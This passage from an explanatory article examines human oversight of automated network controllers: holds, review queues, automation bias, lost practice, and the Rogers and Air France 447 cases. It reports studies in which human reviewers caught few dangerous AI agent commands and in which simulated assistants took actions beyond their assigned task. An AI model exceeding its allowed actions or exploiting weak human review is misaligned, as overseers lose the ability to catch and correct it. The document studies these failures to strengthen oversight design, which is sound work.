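If no operator responds to a proposal, it should expire without being carried out, because silence must never count as approval. If an operator first opens a 02:13 proposal at 08:00, its description of the network is out of date, so the controller has to take new readings and write a new proposal. With a confirmed commit, silence does cause a change, but only a rollback that an operator approved beforehand.

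The case should stay open and pass to a second engineer. If link A–B is down, customers can lose up to 2,250 gigabytes of data for every five minutes without an answer, so an urgent case needs a short deadline. The second engineer should receive the whole history, including who has already seen the case and what they tested.

The case also has to remain visible to everyone on duty until somebody closes it. Wu points out that existing tools do this badly. When an AI agent pauses for human review, the pause happens inside that agent's own software, and no standard signal lets a central system monitor, escalate or resolve the request. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, can't mark a step as suspended and awaiting approval. A carrier that uses agents from several suppliers would therefore have to build its own shared list of open cases.

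### Who may end the hold?

A carrier should make it easy to start a hold and harder to end one, because a mistaken stop leaves the network with less automation for a while, whereas an agent restarted too early goes back to work on bad data. Smith and Pai give human operators the right to stop or pause the agent at any time, and the agent may not delay the stop or ask for confirmation.

A sensible rule is that anyone on duty may start a hold, but only the operator responsible for the case may end it. The controller should not end its own hold, even when the measurements agree again. If router A reports at 02:20 that the link is up, the contradiction disappears, but nobody knows why A reported it down earlier or whether it will do so again.

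The operator needs evidence that explains the contradiction. Suppose B's counter shows at 02:15 that 60 Gb/s is arriving from A, and test packets from B reach A. This means the link works in both directions and A's status report was false. The operator can end the hold once the controller stops using A's status reports, and an engineer can repair router A's software later. If B's counter shows nothing arriving and packets from B don't reach A either, the link is probably down. The operator can then request a proposal to move 40 Gb/s to the path through C, where it would fit.

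AWS also waited for more than the symptoms to disappear before turning automation back on. Engineers re-enabled automatic failover at 2:09 p.m., shortly after the service that supplied the new servers had fully recovered. In every region, AWS disabled the DNS automation that had started the outage, and said it would fix the fault and add protection against incorrect changes before re-enabling it.

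Under the strict form, ending a hold only allows the controller to make proposals again, and each still needs approval. Under bounded autonomy, ending a hold also restores the controller's pre-authorised actions. A carrier could restore these only after the controller's first few proposals have proved sound.

### How long a case waits

A single reviewer who takes six minutes per case can handle ten an hour. The simplest queueing model assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the reviewer takes cases in order. If λ is the number of cases that arrive each hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle, the average time from arrival to the end of the review is

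*W* = 1/(μ − λ) hours.

With μ at ten, the time rises slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Cases an hour | Average time per case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 12 minutes | 1 |
| **8** | 30 minutes | 4 |
| **9** | 60 minutes | 9 |
| **9.5** | 2 hours | 19 |
| **10 or more** | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At nine cases an hour, each case takes an average of 60 minutes, of which 54 are spent waiting and only six in review. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut that average to about seven and a half minutes. Carriers therefore need spare reviewing time, even though it looks wasteful on a quiet day.

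A controller that makes a decision every five minutes could send 12 proposals an hour, which is more than one reviewer can handle. Many decisions will need no change, but a carrier may have several controllers. Wu considers constantly escalating to humans usually impractical because agents handle so much data so quickly.

### Why faults overload the queue

Cases from a network fault don't arrive independently. One broken link can cause alarms from the routers at both ends, from the neighbours that lose routes through it, and from every service that used it. Suppose a fault produces 30 cases at once and nothing else happens that day. The formula gives about seven minutes per case for that day's average rate of 1.25 cases an hour. But because the cases arrive together, the last one isn't finished for three hours, and the average is 93 minutes.

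Repeated alarms add to the reviewer's load. Smith and Pai's default is to repeat an alarm every 300 seconds. If each repeat opened a new case, a single unresolved fault could produce 12 cases an hour and overload a reviewer by itself.

Expired requests can have the same effect if they return as new ones. During the 2025 AWS outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish contact with a very large number of them. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, the system queued new attempts, and it stopped making progress. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system to clear the queues. To prevent this in human review, a case should keep its place in the queue when its proposal expires.

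AWS also plans to limit incoming work in one of its systems based on queue length. A controller could follow a similar rule and stop sending routine proposals while urgent cases are waiting.

Grouping related alarms shortens the queue much more. If software combines the 30 cases into three groups, and each group takes 20 minutes to review because it contains more evidence, the reviewer finishes in one hour instead of three. The software can group alarms that start within a few seconds of each other and concern the same link or path.

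Grouping alarms can also hide a second, simultaneous fault. If the software treats traffic on A–B as a minor detail of a "link down" alarm and suppresses it, the operator never learns that the readings conflict. The software should keep every original alarm in the case and never suppress conflicting readings. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, recommends automated alarm prioritisation so that staff can focus on important alarms. It also recommends that Rogers, the carrier, keep auditing how its own system ranks and combines alarms.

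### Why operators need separate access: the Rogers outage

On 8 July 2022, Rogers lost its mobile and fixed-line networks across Canada, which left its staff much less able to repair the fault. At 4:43 a.m., engineers had removed a filter from a router during an upgrade. Routing information then flooded the core routers, which carried traffic for both networks. By 4:58 a.m. the core routers could no longer process traffic, and more than 12 million customers lost service.

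Rogers's network for managing its equipment ran over its core network, so remote staff couldn't log in when the core failed. The operations centre had no backup connection from another provider either, and Rogers had to send people to the routers. Xona Partners found that staff reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began.

Rogers staff also relied on the company's own phone and internet services to communicate, so even a clear notice would have been of little use to an engineer whose phone did not work. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company sent SIM cards from other carriers to its remote sites.

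Without access to the routers' error logs, engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that night, and the engineers first focused on the wrong one. The routers also had no automatic rollback like the one a confirmed commit provides, though Xona Partners could not establish whether it would have helped.

Senior reviewers were not alerted to the risk before the outage. An algorithm first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. It rated the sixth phase, which caused the outage, as low risk, so the change needed no laboratory test or higher approval. The earlier successes were poor evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because it made a different and more dangerous change.

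Rogers has since built a physically separate management network, connected its operations centre and other critical sites through other providers, and given its incident teams backup communications. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) states that Rogers had confirmed that it had implemented all measures, including the review's further recommendations.

In the four-router network, an operator connected to router D needs a way to reach A that does not cross any of the four links. This could be a mobile connection from another carrier to A's console port, which accepts commands even when the router has no working routes. The notice, the login servers and the engineers' phones also need to work without those links. Rogers' drills before 2022 did not reveal that staff lacked backup phones or that the operations centre lacked a second connection. A more realistic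 drill would block all management traffic over the production network and require the operator to receive a notice, log in to router A and end a hold.

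## Do human reviewers catch bad changes?

In recent experiments with AI agents, human reviewers caught anywhere from about one in seven bad actions to about three in four. None of those experiments tested network engineers. The confirmation gate depends on this ability, because it adds safety only when the operator detects errors that the controller missed. For that, the operator needs four things:

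- **Independent information.** Suppose the counters on the path through C are stuck at 50 Gb/s while the real load has risen to 70. The controller proposes moving 40 Gb/s there. If the operator's screen shows the same counters, the operator will make the same mistake.
- **Enough time.** The operator has to read the evidence and perhaps send test packets, which is difficult with a long queue of cases.
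- **Enough skill.** Somebody who has never seen a stuck counter is unlikely to suspect one.
- **Freedom to refuse.** If managers blame operators for slow repairs but never for approving a bad proposal, approval is the safer choice for the operator.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking it against other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the computer didn't report it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999.

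*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students each completed eight short flights on a simple simulator, with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

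| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed events, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce** | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| **False instructions followed, out of 6** | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| **Correct responses to the other 88 events** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance but caused errors that the other students hardly ever made. Its false instructions are the most relevant to a confirmation gate, because they resemble wrong proposals. The students followed about two thirds of these instructions, although accurate instruments on the same screen showed they were wrong. Students who thought of the aid as responsible for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

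Professionals make errors similar to those the students made in the joystick task. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

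Expertise helps a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with paid online participants on a tutoring task. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency grows when people handle several tasks at once, as operators do during an outage.

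In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to check whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against a party that had not responded. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the two together generally did better than either alone.

The cases a fail-safe controller escalates may be harder. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that went to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model had got 76 of them wrong, and people working without help answered only 19% of those correctly. When shown the model's top two answers, they got 25% right, a difference that could be due to chance. The same help raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had got right, where no correction was needed. A network operator has an advantage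 because a test packet or a reading from another router can provide evidence the model never had.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice operators need for the moments when it hands control back. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on studies of industrial plants and flight decks. The argument has several steps:

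1. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the cases its designers could not automate.
2. Skills fade without use. People also recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice.
3. An operator who controls a process by hand has an up-to-date picture of it, which takes time to build. Some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for this purpose. Someone who takes over suddenly has to decide with very little information.
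4. Watching the automation doesn't preserve that picture. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.
5. Something is probably wrong when the automation hands over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person checking its decisions can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. An operator can check by hand that 40 Gb/s of rerouted traffic fits on one path in the four-router network, but would have to rely on a verifier to check a new set of paths across 1,000 links.

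The strict form avoids part of this problem because operators make decisions every day, but approving a diagnosis exercises less skill than making one. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. A carrier could have engineers diagnose some faults without seeing the controller's analysis. Such practice takes more effort as the controller improves, because fewer real faults need a human. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

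A hold gives the operator some of the time that Bainbridge considered necessary. The designers of an aircraft autopilot have no such option.

### Air France 447: a correct handover that failed

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic. According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the official French investigation, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds temporarily disagreed. The flight control system rejected the data, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes it was designed to do. The autopilot then disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the aircraft.

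Two copilots were at the controls of Air France 447 after the captain left the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and recognised the deviation late. Neither copilot had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. It hit the ocean within four and a half minutes of leaving its cruising altitude, killing all 228 people on board.

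The automation detected a telemetry conflict and stopped relying on the data, as a fail-safe controller should. The people who took over had little time, had not practised the task and misread the situation, much as Bainbridge had described.

The comparison with a network operations centre is limited because network operators have more time than pilots and more safeguards against mistakes. When an autopilot disconnects, somebody has to fly the aircraft immediately, and a wrong input takes effect at once. When a network controller stops, the routers keep forwarding packets, so the operator can spend ten minutes on tests before changing anything. A gate can also check the operator's chosen change against the invariants, and a confirmed commit can reverse it.

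In other respects, the network operator's task may be harder, because a contradiction in a large network may fit no existing procedure. Flight 447's crew had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed, although they didn't use it. A single accident also can't show how often handovers fail, because successful ones don't lead to accident investigations.

### A high approval rate is not an error rate

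Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most commands are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those, so a high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless.

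Suppose a controller makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them harmful. Two very different operators can have the same approval rate:

| | Operator who catches every error | Operator who catches none |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful proposals rejected** | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **Harmless proposals rejected** | 10 of 980 | 30 of 980 |
| **Approval rate** | 97% | 97% |

To measure how often reviewers catch bad changes, a carrier has to know which proposals were harmful. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring. They caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

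An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed (about 5%), so they were even less likely to spot a dangerous command when the classifier had missed it. This result counts against designs that use humans to catch what software misses.

Anthropic ran the study to support making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes would not damage their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live network. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

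Independent studies found higher detection rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to judge requests from an AI agent. In a typical harmful case, the agent asked to send an approved recipient a file built from data the user had said not to share. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond its assigned task.

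| Experiment | Reviewers | How common were bad requests? | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| **Hossain and colleagues, short description only** | 20 volunteers | Half | 45% |
| **Hossain and colleagues, full log** | 20 volunteers | Half | 68% |
| **Hossain and colleagues, assembled evidence** | 20 volunteers | Half | 76% |
| **Yan, approval of every action** | 34 members of the public | 7 of 18 | 60% |

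The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. For example, a participant in Yan's experiment who approved unrequested travel insurance may have wanted it. Still, detection was lowest where bad requests were rare, and a carrier would be unlikely to keep a controller if half its proposals were harmful. The higher detection rates are therefore probably too optimistic for network operations.

There is less evidence from people who do similar work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in it, the time they have and how tired they are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, for example because users switched off the prompts.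 In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) is the study with the setting closest to a network operations centre. Eight on-call engineers at a software company worked with an AI agent on real incidents and made the decisions themselves. But the study aimed to improve runbooks, the written instructions for handling incidents, not to test whether engineers catch harmful changes. No published experiment appears to measure this for network engineers.

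### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

**Showing reviewers the evidence** has the best support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log of events approved 32.5%. With the extra information, the median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 88%.

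A fourth group saw the same facts, but with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated in one sentence. This group approved 24% of the harmful requests. After adjustment, its approval rate was about eight percentage points lower than that of the group shown the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 20 points lower to four points higher, so the extra benefit is uncertain. In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved seven of 30 harmful requests.

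This supports a notice like the earlier one about link A–B, which puts the conflicting readings and the risk of acting in one place. None of these experiments tested whether showing reviewers conflicting data works better before a recommendation than after it. The students in the flight simulator could see the correct gauges but still followed the computer. The results of *AI Knows Best?* support sending uncertain cases to reviewers without a recommendation.

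**Asking for the reviewer's own diagnosis first** should keep the controller's answer from influencing it. The evidence is indirect. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that questions prompting people to reflect on an AI's advice made them more likely to follow correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Showing people the AI's past performance worked less well, and they still tended to follow its advice when it was wrong. A diagnosis made first also helps only if the reviewer can solve the case, and people rarely solved the questions that the AI model had got wrong.

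Carriers can plant test cases to measure how often operators catch errors, rather than guessing from approval rates. If operators catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%, although the true rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%. The gate must discard every planted proposal, even if an operator approves it. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* proposes regularly sending a person a sample of automatically handled cases to keep operators alert, but does not test the idea. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Carriers should therefore keep the tests rare and tell operators that they take place.

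The evidence for **requiring two approvers** is disappointing. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student shared a screen with the first and had arithmetic problems to solve, so this was not a test of two independent reviews. A second operator, like an additional AI validator, adds little if both rely on the same faulty counter. The second approver should use a different source of evidence and answer before seeing the first approver's decision.

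In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to the computer's instructions made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check the instructions. Students who learned about automation bias and its two types of error followed 2.59 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training. Learning about the bias did not reduce omission errors, so it would be of little help when a controller fails to report a problem.

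**Asking less often** has mixed support. The drop in detection from 17% to 5% over a session suggests that repeated requests wear reviewers down. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that they consider plans more carefully, but 39% isn't a detection rate, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another approach.

To reduce the number of requests, Yan had one group set standing rules, such as "never delete" or "ask before spending", before the assistant began. These participants received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. A carrier could instead combine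 related changes into one plan for approval, as long as the operator can still see each change and its effects.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka's training results suggest that this awareness helps but is not nearly enough by itself.

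Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover overseers' skill and their freedom to refuse, but do not set a minimum detection rate or require a person to approve every action, so bounded autonomy could comply. The Act requires two people to check a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance.

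Most network controllers probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure. Annex III includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include public telecommunications networks. But recital 55 describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health, safety and property, and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Fire-alarm controls in a cloud data centre are one of its examples. A controller that chooses paths for traffic is part of how the network functions.

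The answer is less clear for a controller whose failure could block emergency calls, because the Act's general definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. The Act does not cover a controller that uses no AI, only fixed rules written by engineers.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component of certain products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts.

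## When does waiting for an operator cost more than acting?

Waiting for an operator is worse than acting when the controller is probably right, the fault does a lot of damage every minute, and a wrong action would do little harm. Designers who choose a fail-safe default assume that these conditions seldom occur together. Smith and Pai give no measurements to support their premise that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one.

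### The break-even point

Suppose a controller has found a fault and a possible repair. It can act at once or wait for an operator. Five quantities determine which is cheaper:

- *p* is the chance that the repair is right.
- *c* is the cost of the fault per minute.
- *T* is the wait in minutes.
- *H* is the harm that a wrong repair does.
- *d* is the share of wrong repairs that a reviewer stops.

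If the controller acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If it waits, a right repair comes *T* minutes late, which costs *p* × *c* × *T* on average. The reviewer also misses some wrong repairs, which cost (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Acting at once is therefore cheaper only if

*p* × *c* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *H*.

The left side is the loss from the delay, and the right side is the loss the review prevents. They are equal when *p* = *dH*/(*cT* + *dH*).

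For example, let *c* be 1 and *H* be 300, so that a wrong repair does as much harm as five hours of the fault. The controller should then act at once only if *p* is above these values:

| Wait | Reviewer stops every wrong repair | Reviewer stops half | Reviewer stops 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 minute** | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98% |
| **15 minutes** | 95% | 91% | 74% |
| **2 hours** | 71% | 56% | 26% |

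The last column uses the detection rate from Anthropic's coding study, which is the lowest rate in the experiments on human reviewers. If network engineers had the same detection rate, waiting two hours for their approval would rarely be worthwhile.

Smith and Pai's premise is that *c* × *T* < *H*. This holds in every row of the table, since even two hours of the fault cost 120 and a wrong repair costs 300. Acting at once can still be cheaper, because the premise does not account for how likely each cost is. In this example, the premise fails once the wait reaches five hours, when the break-even point with a perfect reviewer is 50%.

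Their rule applies only when the agent is uncertain, so they could reply that a 95% chance of success is certain enough. But no single threshold for certainty would suit both a one-minute wait and a two-hour wait.

### When the harm also depends on the wait

In some cases, the operator the system is waiting for can also undo a wrong action. The harm from a wrong action then lasts until the operator responds, as does the harm from waiting, so the length of the wait no longer affects whether the system should act or wait.

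The contradiction about link A–B is such a case. Moving all 60 Gb/s to the path through C saves 50 Gb/s if the link is down and loses 10 Gb/s if it is up. Suppose an operator arrives after *T* minutes and corrects whichever mistake the controller has made. With *p* as the chance that the link is down, moving the traffic loses less on average if

*p* × 50 × *T* > (1 − *p*) × 10 × *T*, or *p* > 1/6.

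The hold loses more traffic on average than the move if there is at least a 17% chance that the link is down. The break-even point may be somewhat higher, because 10 Gb/s is the minimum loss on an overloaded path. The calculation also weights all traffic equally, although the move harms customers on the path through C who were not affected by the fault.

The pre-authorised move of 40 Gb/s avoids most of this problem. It loses nothing if the link is up, so it is worth making whenever *p* is above zero, as long as the load reading for the path through C is right.

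### What the model leaves out

The model treats *p* as known, but a controller has only an estimate, which is least reliable when its measurements conflict or its model is out of date. Suppose the controller estimates *p* at 98%, and a perfect reviewer is available. The table shows what happens if the estimate is right and if the true value is 70%:

| Wait | True *p* is 98% | True *p* is 70% |
|---|---|---|
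| **15 minutes** | Acting at once saves 9 | Acting at once costs an extra 80 |
| **2 hours** | Acting at once saves 112 | Acting at once costs an extra 6 |

When the wait for an operator is short, trusting a bad estimate does about nine times as much harm as trusting a good one prevents. When the wait is long, trusting a good estimate prevents more harm than trusting a bad one does. A carrier therefore has a good reason to require confirmation if its operators can answer within minutes, but a weaker reason if its operations centre is empty at night.

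Very rare, very large harms can also dominate the average. Suppose one wrong repair in 1,000 causes a national outage with a harm of 1,000,000 on the same scale, and the others each cause a harm of 300. The average harm rises from 300 to about 1,300, which raises the break-even point for a 15-minute wait from 95% to 99%. A carrier is unlikely to learn this from its own records, because even after 500 wrong repairs there would be a 61% chance that none had caused such an outage.

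Errors can be correlated in two ways. The controller and the reviewer may rely on the same stuck counter, in which case *d* is close to zero and waiting achieves almost nothing. The controller may also repeat one error across many devices. If 100 repairs each have a 5% chance of being wrong, about five will be wrong when the errors are independent. But if all the repairs depend on one diagnosis, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong, which could use up the network's spare capacity at once.

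Smith and Pai's rate limits only partly contain an error that many agents share. Each agent controls one device and may make five repairs an hour by default, so the agents on 1,000 routers could make 5,000 repairs an hour without any of them exceeding its limit. A carrier that wants to contain such an error also needs a limit for the whole network.

### Four faults that need different answers

| Fault | Cost of waiting | How easily engineers can undo the action | Suitable default |
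|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut link** | High from the first second | Easily | The router switches to a pre-authorised backup |
| **Traffic flood** | Grows within minutes | Easily, if the limit expires by itself | The controller applies a pre-authorised temporary limit |
| **Slow capacity shortage** | None for weeks | Depends on the change | An operator confirms |
| **Fault that needs a routing-policy change** | Varies widely | Only partly, because other networks react | An operator confirms |

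When a link is cut, there is no time to wait for an operator to confirm a response. If link A–B fails, a 15-minute wait loses up to 6,750 gigabytes of data. The router can switch to its stored backup path without waiting, and an operator can confirm any further changes later.

An AI agent that follows Smith and Pai's rules would probably do nothing when the link between two routers is cut. The cut can end both the session in which the routers exchange routes and the faster session that tests the link. If the agent classes both as critical, its rule on simultaneous anomalies stops all repairs. That is sensible if the routers have a working backup, but otherwise it delays a repair that nothing else will make.

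A traffic flood breaks the model's assumption that each minute of delay does the same damage. A flood that starts at 1 Gb/s and doubles every minute fills the 50 Gb/s of spare capacity on the path through C in less than six minutes. An operator who answers after 15 minutes is too late to prevent the damage. Instead of waiting, the controller could limit traffic to the affected destination for a few minutes.

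The main risk is that a popular broadcast looks like an attack and the limit blocks real customers. A short limit keeps that harm small, and an operator can confirm any extension. Bilal and colleagues cite an intrusion-detection system that similarly triggers a bounded response as evidence of an attack accumulates, without changing the wider configuration.

Operator confirmation is easiest to justify for **a slow capacity shortage**. If the load on a path grows from 60 Gb/s by 1 Gb/s a week, it takes 35 weeks to reach 95 Gb/s. Until then, the loss per minute is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero and waiting can't do more harm than acting at once.

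**A routing-policy change** alters which routes a network accepts from other networks or announces to them. A mistake can spread beyond the carrier's own routers, and restoring the old policy doesn't immediately reverse what other networks did in response. If *H* is 30,000 and *c* is 1, a two-hour wait is worse than acting only if *p* exceeds 99.6%. Smith and Pai go beyond requiring confirmation and prohibit their agent from ever changing routing policy, even with an operator override, so a human has to make the change by other means.

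This prohibition has a drawback when a routing policy is the fault. The Rogers outage of 2022 began when engineers removed a routing filter, so the repair was also a change to routing policy. If such an outage costs 100 times as much per minute as the fault in the earlier example, the break-even point for a two-hour wait falls from 99.6% to 71%. A confirmed commit, which the operator approves before the outage begins, is a better safeguard here than letting the controller change routing policy without approval.

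### What T-Mobile's storm figures measure

T-Mobile's recovery from Winter Storm Fern, described earlier, was fast and used extensive automation. The French technology site KultureGeek notes that the recovery figures come from the company and do not show how much AI contributed.

T-Mobile has also published higher figures, apparently for the same storm. They show service restored to 68% of affected customers within an hour instead of 66%, and to 98% within eight hours instead of 90%. Depending on the version, either 10% or 2% of affected customers were still without service after eight hours. The two versions may count different customers or define restoration differently.

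Neither version shows what would have happened without the software. Some customers may have regained service because local power returned or staff started generators. T-Mobile also says its self-organising network made tens of thousands of automatic adjustments during major events such as Fern. That number shows how active the software was, but an adjustment may have restored service, made no difference or corrected an earlier adjustment.

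A fair comparison would need similar faults repaired with and without automation. The long outages at Google and Rogers can't serve as the cases without automation, because most of the delay came from finding the cause or regaining access, while *T* measures only the wait for an operator's decision. T-Mobile reports that network teams optimised coverage remotely in about an hour after a tornado, but this can't serve either, because it was a different event and the teams may have used automation.

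A carrier can collect better evidence by starting with strict confirmation. For each proposal, it records when the controller was ready to act, when the operator decided, how much loss the fault caused in between, and whether the proposal was right. It can use these records to estimate *p*, *c* and *T* for each type of action, and planted test cases to estimate *d*.

The carrier can also use the record to identify actions that no longer need confirmation. If 59 proposals of one type are all correct, the carrier can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is above 95%, provided that errors are independent and conditions stay the same. That rate would meet the threshold for a 15-minute wait in the first example, but the carrier would still know almost nothing about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 mistakes.

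### Should an operator confirm every change?

Few carriers or researchers argue that operators should confirm every change. The LLM4Net draft described earlier comes closest. AT&T takes a narrower position and, according to KultureGeek, keeps human validation for critical changes.

The case for strict confirmation is strongest when the operator answers quickly and the controller's confidence is poorly tested. Strict confirmation also needs no list of safe actions, so nobody can add a dangerous one by mistake.

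The main objection to waiting for an operator concerns speed. In a July 2026 problem statement, Wu writes that constant escalation to humans is usually impractical because of the speed and volume of the data, and describes a mismatch between "machine-speed execution and human-speed oversight". Wu adds that safety checks that send unusual cases to a human do not scale in fast or busy environments.

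Wu supports this with reasoning but doesn't measure how many cases reach operators. The amount of human work depends more on how many changes agents propose than on how much data they read, since an agent can read a million measurements and propose one change. If 1,000 agents each proposed the five repairs an hour that Smith and Pai allow, a carrier would need 500 reviewers who could each handle ten an hour. On a day with few proposals, a few reviewers might be enough.

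Wu lists weak human oversight among the problems to solve, so the problem statement is not an argument for removing people. Wu also objects that most current controls can only leave an agent running or stop it. Stopping an agent can destroy the record of what it was doing, so nobody can resume the work. Wu wants standard ways to redirect an agent, narrow its scope, suspend a task, or roll it back. A fail-safe controller could use these controls to pause one repair while the rest continue, and the operator could then resume that repair without repeating the diagnosis.

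### Should operators pre-authorise reversible actions?

Bilal and colleagues favour letting an agent examine almost anything but act alone only when the action has a low impact and strong verification supports it. Their caution reflects their direct audit of 28 studies of language models in operations, of which only 13 covered operational systems and none demonstrated broad closed-loop control.

They divide actions into two groups. Low-risk actions have a well-tested rollback. High-risk actions have lasting side effects or change something that other parts of the system rely on, as a permanent configuration edit can. The carrier should enforce this division in software outside the model. Bilal and colleagues also propose a risk score for each change, Δ:

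Risk(Δ) = α × Blast(Δ) + β × Novelty(Δ) + γ × (1 − Coverage(Δ)).

Blast is the change's potential impact, Novelty is how much it differs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage is how thoroughly tests have exercised the settings it touches. The carrier chooses the weights α, β and γ, and the score above which the controller may not act alone. With each weight set to 1 and each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, a small traffic move might score 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and a new routing policy might score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1. Low test coverage raises the score, so the controller has less freedom to act alone when engineers know less about a change's effects.

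Smith and Pai also prefer reversible actions. Their agent may take an irreversible action only for a critical fault, and by default at most once a day per target. After any repair, it must roll back if it detects even a warning-level deterioration, because waiting until the deterioration is critical would let avoidable damage build up.

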